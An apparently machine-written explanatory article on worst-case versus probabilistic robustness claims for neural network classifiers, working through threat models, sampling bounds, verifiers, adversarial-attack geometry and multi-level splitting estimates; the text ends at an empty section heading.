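# Worst-case adversaries and random nature as threat models in neural network robustness claims

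## Two kinds of robustness claim

A neural network is robust when small changes to its input do not disrupt its output. The term is used most often for classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "stop sign" to an input such as a photograph. A classifier that labels the clean photograph correctly may still fail on a copy with some sensor noise, or on a copy that somebody has altered pixel by pixel to fool it. Engineers call the tests for both kinds of failure robustness tests, but the first measures how often changes that arise by chance make the network fail, while the second checks whether any allowed change can make it fail.

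Which question matters depends on the threat model, which specifies what produces the inputs, what it may change and what it knows about the network. An adversary chooses inputs to make the network fail. Random nature is a source of inputs, such as sensor noise or weather, whose behaviour does not depend on the network. A network that an adversary can easily break may still work well where nobody attacks it, so years of reliable operation in bad weather do not show that a network would withstand an attack.

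### Classifiers, perturbation sets and violations

A neural network classifier is a function f that takes a vector x of d numbers and returns one label from a finite set. For MNIST, a standard test collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, d is 28 × 28 = 784 and the labels are the digits 0 to 9. The network computes a score for each label i, called the logit zᵢ(x), and f returns the label with the highest logit.

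A robustness claim needs a starting input x₀ and a perturbation set S, the set of changed inputs that the claim covers. Usually S is a norm ball, which contains all inputs within distance ε of x₀. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 lets every pixel of an 8-bit image change by up to one brightness level at once. Such a ball contains too many images to check one by one. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) puts the number of neighbours of a single MNIST picture at over 10²⁰⁰.

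A violation is an input in S on which the network breaks the required property, for example by changing its label. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, turn the property into a number, s(x), which is zero or more exactly when x is a violation. For a change of label the function is

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of [zᵢ(x) − z_c(x)],

where c is the label that the network gives x₀. Suppose that the logits for a clean photograph are 4.1 for "stop", 2.6 for "speed limit" and 0.3 for "yield". Then s = 2.6 − 4.1 = −1.5, and the network has some margin. If a perturbed copy brings the first two logits to 3.0 and 3.2, s is +0.2 and the label has flipped. A tie gives s = 0, which counts as a violation.

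The property does not have to concern labels. Webb and colleagues also consider ACAS Xu, a set of networks that choose one of five steering decisions for an unmanned aircraft to avoid another aircraft. For these networks, s encodes rules about which decisions are acceptable for a given relation between the two aircraft.

In the label version, the meaning of a score depends on which label the network's output is compared with. Webb and colleagues compare the output for the perturbed input with the network's own label for x₀. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) keeps the threshold at s(x) ≥ 0 but compares with the true label. If a network labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign and still does so under every perturbation, it is perfectly robust by the first definition and not robust at all by the second.

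### The two claims and the threats they answer

Worst-case robustness means that S contains no violations. Probabilistic robustness means that the violation rate, which is the probability that an input drawn from an input model p is a violation, does not exceed a tolerance ρ. The input model is the probability distribution from which the perturbed inputs are assumed to come. A common choice is the uniform distribution over the norm ball.

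| | Worst-case robustness | Probabilistic robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | for every x in S, s(x) < 0 | P(s(X) ≥ 0) ≤ ρ, for X drawn from p |
| What one must specify | S | S, p and ρ |
| What produces the input | an adversary, after the network is fixed | random nature, without regard to the network |
| What one violation proves | the claim is false | only that violations exist |

Authors also report probabilistic robustness as a score equal to one minus the violation rate. Zhao (2025) defines it this way in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* and interprets it as the proportion of randomly perturbed inputs on which the prediction does not change.

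The most important row is the one on what produces the input. Once the network is fixed, an adversary can copy or query it and then choose x to make it fail, so even rare violations matter if one is within reach and the adversary can find it. (A norm ball is a poor model of the limits on what real attackers can change and learn.) Under random nature, rain may be heavy and a camera may produce far more noise at night than by day, but these conditions aren't tailored to defeat this particular network.

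Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) made this distinction early, in *Robustness of Neural Networks*. They thought the "for every x" requirement was sensible under certain threat models but too strong for networks in non-malicious settings, where nearby inputs are not equally likely and a failure on a very improbable one may be acceptable. Their definition is related to the one in the table. It requires that, for pairs of nearby inputs drawn from the real-world distribution, the distance between the outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε (their ε is a tolerance, not a radius). Zhao similarly links worst-case claims to security and probabilistic ones to safety and reliability.

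Webb and colleagues argue that full formal verification is neither necessary nor realistic for many, if not most, applications, since most tolerate some level of risk. This is a good argument when no attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker's inputs do not come from the input distribution p, so a tolerable violation rate under p is a poor measure of the risk from an attack.

Choosing p takes judgement even when the threat is random nature. Webb and colleagues allow p to give extra weight to violations that would do more damage. That may help a manufacturer set priorities, but the result is then no longer how often failures will occur. Mu and Lim also object to the tolerance, because somebody has to justify it. A worst-case claim requires no choice of p or tolerance, but it still requires a choice of S.

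### Why the implication runs one way

Worst-case robustness implies probabilistic robustness with any tolerance. If s(x) < 0 for every x in S, then S contains no violations, so the violation rate is zero under any input model that puts all its probability on S.

The converse fails. Let the input be a point (x₁, x₂) in the unit square, let S be the whole square, and take a network with two labels, A and B, whose logits are

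z_A(x) = |x₁ − ½| and z_B(x) = 0.

This is a tiny neural network that needs only two of the standard units that compute max(0, t), because |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). With A as the required label, s(x) = −|x₁ − ½|, which is negative everywhere except on the vertical line x₁ = ½, where it is zero. The line has area 0, so a point drawn uniformly from the square lands on it with probability zero. The violation rate is therefore exactly zero even though there are infinitely many violations, and an adversary who has read the formula can find one by setting x₁ to ½.

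The failures of this network are ties, which are arguably a weak kind of failure. If s is continuous and the input model is uniform, a failure rate of zero allows only ties, because any point where s is strictly positive has a patch of such points around it, and a uniform draw hits that patch with positive probability. But a network with step functions can have an s that is strictly positive on the line and negative everywhere else. The input model may also be non-uniform. Suppose the network fails on the whole strip where x₁ > ¾, while p draws only from the left half of the square. The failure rate is again zero, but a quarter of the square consists of failures. Similarly, a noise model that only brightens images gives every darkened image probability zero.

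Webb and colleagues write that a rate of zero corresponds to formal verifiability in the classical sense. The square shows that a network with a rate of zero can still fail on a set of inputs that has probability zero under the chosen p.

A network is worst-case robust on S if and only if its violation rate is zero under every input model p on S. The proof above shows that worst-case robustness implies a zero violation rate under every p. Conversely, if a violation x* exists, the network has a violation rate of 1 under the input model that always returns x*. An adversary is therefore equivalent to a source that chooses p after seeing the network and may put all the probability on one point, whereas random nature's p is set before the network exists.

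A claim with a tolerance ρ above zero allows violations on much more than a line. They can fill any region whose probability is at most ρ. When inputs have thousands of coordinates, such a region can have a tiny probability and still come very close to x₀.

### The violation rate and the confidence in it

Researchers usually estimate a large network's violation rate by drawing inputs from p, running the network on each and counting the violations. This introduces a second probability, which readers often confuse with the violation rate.

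Suppose that a tester draws n inputs independently from p and finds no violation. Let q be the true violation rate. Each draw misses the violations with probability 1 − q, so all n miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is large, such a clean run would be a surprise. Call it too surprising when its probability falls below 5%, and look for the largest q that survives:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

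For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, which gives q ≈ 3/n. The bound is about 0.003 after 1,000 draws without a failure, and about 0.000003 after 1,000,000.

Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without a complication. The paper warns that a complication that has not occurred in the series may still occur, and the same is true of failures in neural networks.

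The 0.3% bounds the network's failure rate under p, while the 95% describes the test. If a network's failure rate exceeds 3/n, a tester who reports "at most 3/n" after every clean run will wrongly pass it at most one time in twenty. The 95% does not mean that the network withstands 95% of perturbations. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra draws than lowering the bound. From the same 1,000 clean draws, a tester can claim a rate of at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, at most 0.46% with 99% confidence, or at most 1.4% with 99.9999% confidence. The 3 in 3/n is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, so the bound loosens only slowly as the confidence rises. At a fixed confidence, a bound ten times smaller takes ten times the draws, and a bound of one in a billion at 95% confidence takes three billion clean ones. This is one reason to use estimators that reach very small rates with far fewer runs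 of the network.

Mu and Lim find the resulting statement, a probability about a probability, confusing, and it is indeed hard to read. They also concede that the claim needs a second number because no finite sample can prove that a rate lies below a cap. That number gives the chance that the sample led to a wrong conclusion.

The 3/n figure is an upper bound on the rate, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but the old agent caused such reactions in about 0.15% of patients. A statistician who starts from that record and assigns a 95% prior probability to a risk below 0.75% ends up 95% sure that the new agent's risk is below 0.11%. This smaller figure depends on the earlier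 record, so a tester with no comparable record for a network has only the 3/n bound.

The derivation also assumes that the draws from p are independent and that the network was fixed before the test. A developer who keeps retraining until a particular set of 1,000 noisy images produces no errors cannot claim the 0.3% bound without testing on fresh draws. No n, however large, makes the result a worst-case claim. A million uniform draws from the unit square would almost certainly produce no errors, even though the network still fails on the line.

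### What verifiers and failed attacks establish

A worst-case verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and either proves that S contains no violation or returns one. A returned violation is easy to check by running the network on it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for such programs, where a tool scores 10 points for either correct answer, 0 for a timeout or "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer.

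Timeouts are common enough to matter. The proposer of one benchmark ran α,β-CROWN, which went on to win the competition, on 60,000 tasks with 1,000 seconds for each, and 2,994 ended without an answer. A proof also may not hold for the network as it runs, because many verification algorithms use exact real numbers while the network uses rounded arithmetic. A point very near the boundary can therefore be a violation on one machine and not on another. The organisers now fix the reference software and do not count a counterexample against another tool's proof if it works only within a numerical tolerance. One entrant, SobolBox, reports "holds" after a search by sampling and optimisation that its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound, so a "holds" in the competition is not always a proof.

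An attack searches for a violation, typically by following the network's gradients to increase s. Finding one disproves the worst-case claim, but a failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because a better search might find a violation. *SoundnessBench* (2024) illustrates this with networks that contain violations planted so that standard attacks miss them. The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

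Robust accuracy, the usual headline figure in this field, is the share of test images for which the worst-case claim holds, not the probability of surviving a perturbation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that researchers can in general only bound it from above, by attacking every image and counting those the model still classifies correctly, and that stronger attacks lower this bound.

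A failed attack does not yield a violation rate either. If a thousand random draws from p produce no violations, the 3/n argument supports a bound of 0.3%. That argument does not apply to a thousand points tried by an attack, because they come from the attack's search rule rather than from p. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), on attacks that reword text, recommends reporting a failed attack together with the search procedure used.

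## A linear classifier under noise and under attack

For a linear classifier, pencil and paper give both the violation rate under noise and the distance to the nearest violation. Take a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so that d = 3,072. Each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The classifier computes

g(x) = w · x + b

and returns label A if g(x) is positive and label B otherwise. The weight vector w has length 1 and entries of equal size, so every entry is +1/√3072 or −1/√3072, about ±0.018. Suppose that g(x₀) = 0.5 for a clean photograph x₀ whose correct label is A. This 0.5 is the margin. Because w has length 1, it is also the straight-line distance from x₀ to the decision boundary, the flat surface where g = 0.

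A perturbation δ changes the score to 0.5 + w · δ, so the label flips when w · δ ≤ −0.5.

### Gaussian noise and the shortest attack

An attacker who knows w can easily find the shortest δ that succeeds. Since w has length 1, w · δ is never less than −‖δ‖, so a successful δ must have length at least 0.5. The vector δ = −0.5w has exactly that length and succeeds, because w · δ = −0.5.

Now let the perturbation be sensor noise that adds an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is normal, and here its variance is

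w₁²σ² + … + w_d²σ² = σ²,

since the squared weights add up to 1. So w · δ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and must fall five standard deviations below its mean to flip the label. With Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the violation rate is

Φ(−0.5/0.1) = Φ(−5) ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million. A tester who tries 1,000 noisy copies will almost certainly see no failure, and by the rule of three it takes about 10 million clean draws to support a bound that low.

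The noise is nevertheless much larger than the attack. Its expected squared length is dσ² = 30.7, so a typical noise vector is about 5.5 long. In 3,072 dimensions, this length hardly varies between draws. Nearly all noisy copies are therefore about eleven times as far from x₀ as the attacker's image, yet the classifier gives nearly all of them the same label as x₀.

### Uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball

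The gap is wider still for the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to eight brightness levels. Let every δᵢ be uniform between −ε and ε. Hoeffding's inequality covers sums of independent bounded terms. If term i always lies in an interval of width cᵢ, the probability that the sum falls t or more below its mean is at most exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²). The term wᵢδᵢ lies between −ε/√d and ε/√d, so cᵢ = 2ε/√d and the squared widths add up to 4ε². With t = 0.5,

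violation rate ≤ exp(−t²/(2ε²)) = exp(−127) < 10⁻⁵⁵.

Even this bound is loose, because the inequality uses only the widths of the intervals. A version that also uses the variance of the uniform distribution puts the failure rate below 10⁻¹⁶⁵, so no feasible amount of random sampling would find a failure.

The attacker shifts every value by the same amount a, downward where the weight is positive and upward where it is negative. Each of the d terms then contributes −a/√d, so the score falls by a√d. The score reaches zero when a√d = 0.5, which gives a = 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3/255, less than a third of what the ball allows. In an 8-bit image, where values change in whole levels, shifting about 70% of the values by two levels and the rest by three is enough. An attacker who uses all eight levels lowers the score to −1.24.

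### Why random signs cancel

Each perturbation changes the score by a sum of d = 3,072 small terms. If all the terms have size a/√d and the same sign, they add up to a√d. If their signs are random, most of them cancel, and the typical total is only √d · a/√d = a. An attacker who knows w can give every term the same sign, which makes the total larger by a factor of √d, here about 55.

The ratio of eleven in the Gaussian example comes from the same factor. The noise's ordinary fluctuations reach the boundary only when σ rises to 0.5, at which point the classifier fails on 16% of draws. Noise at that level has a length of about 27.7, which is 55 times the attacker's 0.5. At σ = 0.1 the noise is a fifth as long, which gives the ratio of eleven.

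If the margin stays at 0.5, neither violation rate depends on d, but how far an attacker can move the score does. With fewer than about 250 inputs, changing each value by up to eight levels cannot move the score by 0.5, so the ball contains no violation. With the 150,528 inputs of a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by a third of a level is enough. The test with random noise finds no violations in either case.

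The ℓ∞ result depends on the equal weights. If w had a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, the score could move by at most 0.031 inside the ball and the classifier would be worst-case robust there, while Hoeffding's bound would still be 10⁻⁵⁵. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, therefore assumes a randomly chosen weight vector in the √d result for linear classifiers, which makes such lopsided weights very unlikely.

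### How flat the boundaries of real networks are

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the √d gap does not automatically carry over. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that it does when the curvature is small enough relative to the distance from x₀ to the boundary. Moving in a random direction then changes the label only after about √d times that distance. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. They define the curvature as one over the smallest of these balls' radii, so a flat boundary has zero curvature.

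Their theorem also covers an attacker who picks the worst combination of m randomly drawn directions. The perturbation needed to change the label is then about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. In the linear example, an attacker with 31 random directions, 1% of the total, needs a perturbation about 5 long, whereas Gaussian noise of length 5.5 flipped the label only 3 times in 10 million.

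For m = d/1000, the theorem requires the balls to have a radius of at least roughly 5,000 times the distance to the boundary, and the condition is far stricter for a single random direction. Curvature in so many dimensions is hard to measure, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries. In these slices, the boundaries were nearly straight except where the regions of several labels meet.

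The measured distances are better evidence. On four image classifiers, two of them trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), the shortest perturbation found within m random directions was on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the length predicted by the √(d/m) multiple, for every m tested from d/4 down to d/100. These averages test the partly random attacker well, but they stop at m = d/100, so conclusions about pure noise require extrapolation.

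### Noise that misses what an attack finds

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, start from the same flat boundary. If it passes at distance ε from an image in n dimensions, and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius δ ≥ ε, the probability of crossing is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For the linear example, with ε = 0.5, δ = 5.5 and n = 3,072, the bound is about 2 in a million, somewhat looser than the exact Gaussian figure. If the noise is only twice as long as the shortest attack, the bound falls below 10⁻¹⁹².

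This concerns one image near one boundary. Sutton and colleagues show that a classifier can be accurate even when almost all its inputs are near the boundary. They draw each of two classes from a ball of radius 1, with the centres 2ε apart, and separate the classes with the plane halfway between the centres. In high dimensions most of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so a typical point is about ε from the boundary. With ε = 0.05, 10,000 dimensions and uniform sampling, their bounds imply that the classifier mislabels at most 2 points in a million, and that an attack of length 0.1 can flip all but 2 in a million. Random perturbations of length up to 0.5 flip at most 0.4% of points.

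Random testing can miss a weakness that an attack finds only when typical points keep some distance from the boundary while the noise's push towards it shrinks with dimension. When the classes are two half-balls whose flat faces touch, typical points lie within about 1/√n of the boundary, which is also about how far random noise moves a point towards it. The failure rate then stays above a fixed positive level however large n becomes, so random testing exposes the weakness. Sutton and colleagues note that noise of fixed ℓ∞ size, whose length grows with √n, behaves differently. In the linear example, its violation rate was tiny but did not shrink as the dimension grew.

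Their experiments used CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories, with the same 3,072 inputs), two other small data sets and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they trained a separate network for each pair of categories, searched for a short attack on each image, and then drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii up to ten times the attack's length. The attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. Among those images, at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations flipped the label for 0.17% at twice the attack's length, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. Two standard ImageNet networks resisted noise better, with shares of 2.5% and 1.4% at ten times the attack's length, although attacks succeeded on 94% and 97% of images.

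The 40.57% is far too high for a flat boundary at the recorded distance, where about 1 image in 30,000 would fail. One likely reason is that Sutton and colleagues recorded the shortest successful step in the direction their attack chose, and another direction may have a shorter one. If the true distance were smaller by a factor of 1.6, about 40% of images would fail even with a flat boundary. Curvature could also account for the excess. Either way, the experiment supports the qualitative claim that noise is a poor detector of attacks but does not confirm the exponential formula.

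### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, run the same geometry in the opposite direction. Where Sutton and colleagues stress how seldom noise reveals an attack, Ford and colleagues ask how close an attack must be once noise does cause errors. For a linear classifier with error rate μ in Gaussian noise, the distance to the nearest error is

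distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Putting in σ = 0.1 and μ = Φ(−5) returns the margin of 0.5. Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which places an error at distance 0.23, although the noisy images lie about 5.5 away. Even 99.9% accuracy in that noise means an error at distance 0.31. On this reading, nobody should be surprised that attacks are so short, because networks do make errors in noise and the short attacks follow.

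Part of the argument holds for every classifier. Let E be the set of inputs on which the network errs, and let μ be its probability under Gaussian noise around x₀, with μ below one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, when a set of probability μ is enlarged to include every point within a given distance of it, it gains at least as much probability as a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. At least half of all noisy images therefore lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For example, if a network errs on one noisy image in a million at σ = 0.1, at least half of its noisy images are within 0.48 of an error.

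The inequality applies to noisy images, which lie about 5.5 from the clean image x₀. Suppose that a network errs on exactly those inputs that lie more than 5.71 from x₀. About 1% of noisy images are errors, and a typical noisy image is only about 0.17 from one, as the inequality requires. But x₀ is 5.71 from the nearest error. Concluding that x₀ also has an error nearby requires assuming that the decision boundary is roughly flat between x₀ and the noisy images.

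Ford and colleagues tested that assumption on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained ordinarily, some on noisy images and one by adversarial training. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network erred 1% of the time. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back into the perturbation set after each one. A flat boundary would put this error 2.33σ away, and for most images the distance was close to that. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than a flat boundary would put them. For the noisy images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the isoperimetric limit in the five networks they examined.

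The prediction has exceptions. Adversarial training on MNIST made a network more resistant to small perturbations but did not improve its performance in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a decision boundary that is far from linear. In another example, the ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about an eighth as far away. A noise test for one kind of error can therefore miss a nearer error of another kind.

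The two readings are compatible because they concern different noise levels. In the linear example, 1,000 draws at σ = 0.1 produce no errors. At σ = 0.215, the same classifier errs on about 1% of draws, and the formula recovers the distance of 0.5. If the boundary is flat, a tester can therefore raise the noise until errors appear and estimate how far an attacker must move the input. Without that assumption, a low error rate does not prove that errors are far away. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier so that noise tests can give worst-case guarantees.

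Some theorists have applied the argument to images without added noise. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves that in spaces where probability is highly concentrated, even a modest rate of ordinary error means that at least half of all inputs lie close to an error. Real photographs need not form such a space. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated the concentration of several image benchmarks and concluded that they permit much more robust classifiers than earlier estimates suggested. So the small perturbations that fool today's networks are not an unavoidable result of how images are distributed.

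### Between noise and attack

Attacks take much less computation than millions of random draws, and safety engineers sometimes use them as a cautious substitute for a noise test. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks* (Rossolini, 2026) examined how well this substitution works. In a preliminary comparison, tests with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image found far fewer failures than attacks of the same size, except when the perturbations were large.

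He then builds a family of noise distributions ranging from pure noise to pure attack. Given an attack with direction v (a vector of length 1) and size r, he draws a vector from a normal distribution with mean κv and unit variance in every coordinate, and rescales it to size r. At κ = 0, every direction is equally likely under the ℓ2 norm. As κ grows, the draws cluster around the attack. The *directional perturbation risk* is the probability that such a draw changes the label. This risk is high even at small κ if the attack lies in a broad region of failures, but only at large κ if it lies in an isolated spot.

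Rossolini proposes κ* = D^(1/4) as a reference point that still resembles noise, where D is the number of inputs. It is about 7 for CIFAR-10 and 19 for ImageNet. He used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 to compare PGD with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and with a new "directional noisy" attack, which averages gradients over noisy copies of each image to find broad regions of failure. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate, then the average risk at κ*.

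| Network | PGD, 20 steps | FGSM | Directional noisy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 100%, 1.9% | 70.1%, 8.1% | 87.8%, 8.2% |
| VGG-16 | 100%, 3.6% | 96.2%, 18.6% | 99.9%, 23.4% |
| WideResNet-101 | 99.9%, 1.9% | 83.8%, 10.0% | 98.7%, 13.1% |

Of the three attacks, PGD is the best at making networks fail but the least useful for finding where noise makes them fail. On these networks, κ had to reach between 152 and 202 before the average risk around a PGD attack reached 25%. Even the attack Rossolini designed for this purpose succeeded on most images while the risk at κ* stayed below 25%. He concludes that engineers should report perturbation risk alongside attack success.

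The risk at κ* is a poor estimate of the failure rate under noise. Rossolini justifies the choice of κ* by noting that the angle between a draw and the attack remains close to a right angle. But the component of the draw along v has mean κ and standard deviation 1. For CIFAR-10, isotropic noise leans as far towards the attack as a typical draw at κ* only about once in 20 trillion draws. In the linear example, with perturbations of length 5.5, the failure probability is roughly Φ(κ − 5), which is 3 in 10 million at κ = 0 and about 99% at κ*. Rossolini found that the ranking of images by risk at κ* still resembles their ranking under uniform noise, so the measure may help to order images by vulnerability. But the percentages in the table are likely to overstate how often noise alone would cause a failure, so the gap between attack success and noise risk is probably wider than the table shows.

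He also gives the impression that Fawzi and colleagues traced attacks to sharply curved parts of the boundary, but they reported boundaries with low curvature.

At κ = 5 on ImageNet, the high-risk images were mostly those the network labeled with low confidence, and confident predictions rarely changed. The linear classifier behaves the same way under noise, since a larger margin g(x₀) means a lower violation rate. Confidence protects much less against an attacker, since at κ = 50 many of the confident predictions failed too.

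## Webb and colleagues' proposal to measure a violation rate

The linear classifier's violation rate can be calculated with a formula, but no such formula exists for a network with millions of weights. Plain sampling needs billions of draws when the rate is near one in a billion. Webb and colleagues proposed a way to estimate rates this small and argued that testers should report the rate instead of a verifier's verdict.

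### The argument against a yes-or-no verdict

When a worst-case verifier finds a violation, it gives the same answer whether the network fails on one input in 10³⁰ or one in three. When no violation exists, proving this takes too much computation for many networks in use. Webb and colleagues illustrate both problems with a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Almost certainly nobody can train such a network to be perfectly robust, and even a perfectly robust one would probably be too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the vehicle is safe enough for the road, and it can compare a violation rate with the risk it is willing to accept.

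The distance to the nearest violation gives little information about how common violations are. Suppose one network fails only at a single point 0.5 away from x₀, and another fails everywhere beyond a plane 0.5 away. The distance is the same for both, but sensor noise will never hit the single point.

### Multi-level splitting

Kahn and Harris published the underlying method, multi-level splitting, in 1951 for problems of particle transmission. It replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. The score s(x) is zero or more when x is a violation, and more negative the further the network is from failing. Take rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. An input that reaches zero has also reached every lower threshold, so

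P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If the thresholds are close enough together, a modest sample is enough to estimate each factor. Webb and colleagues use an adaptive version, which chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs from the input model p and compute s for each.
2. Set the next threshold at the score that the best tenth of the inputs reach, or at zero if that score is positive. The share of inputs at or above the threshold is the next factor. It is 0.1 at every level except the last, where it can be larger.
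3. Discard the inputs below the threshold and refill the set to N by copying survivors at random.
4. Spread the copies out with M Metropolis–Hastings moves each. Every move proposes a small random step. If p is uniform, the sampler accepts a step that stays inside the perturbation set and keeps s at or above the threshold, and otherwise leaves the input where it was. For other choices of p, the chance of acceptance also depends on how probable the new point is compared with the old one. After enough moves, the set is close to a fresh sample from the part of p above the threshold.
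5. Return to step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the factors.

The linear classifier with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 is a good test because its exact violation rate is known, at 2.9 in 10 million. Its score, s(x) = −g(x), is normally distributed with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.1.

| Level | Threshold for s | Share of current inputs that reach it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
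| 1 | −0.372 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.267 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.191 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −0.128 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −0.074 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | −0.025 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.00000029 |

Six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million, and the last factor brings the estimate to the exact rate. A plain sample of 10,000 inputs would contain no violation 99.7% of the time.

Webb and colleagues used N = 10,000 and M = 1,000 in their main experiment, so the moves take about 10 million runs of the network per level, or 70 million for the seven levels above. If the copies became fully independent, the estimate would have a relative error of about 7.5%. Plain sampling needs about 600 million runs for the same precision, roughly nine times as many. For a rate of 10⁻¹², splitting takes 120 million runs and plain sampling takes more than 90 trillion.

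If the network has no violations, the thresholds rise without ever reaching zero and the run never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore choose a cut-off, P_min. When the running product falls below it, the program stops and reports a rate of zero.

### Tests against known answers

The best test uses a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Its 500 properties are small enough for exact verifiers, which found violations in 172 and none in the other 328. Splitting found violations for all 172. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed 8 of them and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for a typical splitting run.

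Both methods also returned zero for the other 328 properties, but this means little because those properties have no violations to find. The eight misses do not discredit plain sampling as a way to bound a violation rate. By the rule of three, 10¹⁰ draws without a violation support an upper bound of 3 in 10 billion, and that bound may hold for all eight properties.

The true violation rate isn't known for larger networks, so Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling wherever the rate was high enough for both to estimate. The estimates agreed on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on a network with about two million parameters for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. On the CIFAR-100 network, a splitting run took 5 to 15 minutes and plain sampling took about an hour. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images and needed more moves per level.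 Keeping the best quarter or half of the inputs, instead of the best tenth, biased the estimates.

These comparisons cannot check the very small rates for which splitting is most useful, and at those rates the method can fail without warning. Suppose the score rises gently across most of the perturbation set to a peak of −0.1, and a separate pocket with a hundred-millionth of the probability contains violations. The 10,000 starting inputs will almost certainly miss the pocket. All later inputs descend from them by small steps, which cannot cross the lower-scoring region around the pocket once the threshold exceeds the scores there. The program then raises the threshold towards −0.1 until the product falls below P_min, and reports zero for a network whose true rate is about 10⁻⁸. Repeating the run would almost always give the same wrong answer. Webb and colleagues correctly say that a run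 stopped at the cut-off would have ended with an estimate below P_min, but the true rate may still be higher. The collision results are some evidence that such pockets are uncommon in six dimensions, but they do not settle the matter for images.

### Certificates and near-zero rates on MNIST

Another experiment compares Webb and colleagues' method with worst-case certificates. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had published a way to train networks whose robustness is easier to prove. Their method encloses every output that a perturbation can produce in a convex region and checks the worst point of that region. If that point has the right label, the method certifies the image as robust. The region also contains outputs that no perturbation produces, so the method can fail to certify a robust image.

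Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then for 100 more with the Wong and Kolter method, increasing the ℓ∞ radius to 0.1. At several points they took 50 test images and counted those whose estimated violation rate was below P_min = exp(−250), about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. An image without violations always has an estimated rate of zero, so this count is an upper bound on the number of robust images. The number of images that the Wong and Kolter method certifies is a lower bound.

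The certificate computation ran out of GPU memory for radii of 0.2 and 0.3, and for 0.1 before epoch 32, but the estimates were still available. They showed that the network was already mostly robust at 0.1 before the special training, that the training helped at 0.2, and that robustness at 0.3 began to decline after about 20 epochs of it. A verifier that returned "not robust" throughout at 0.3 would not have shown the decline.

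Webb and colleagues add that their upper bound gets arbitrarily tighter as P_min goes to zero. But the bound can fall only to the share of images with a violation rate of zero, and those images may still have violations.

### What the estimate supports

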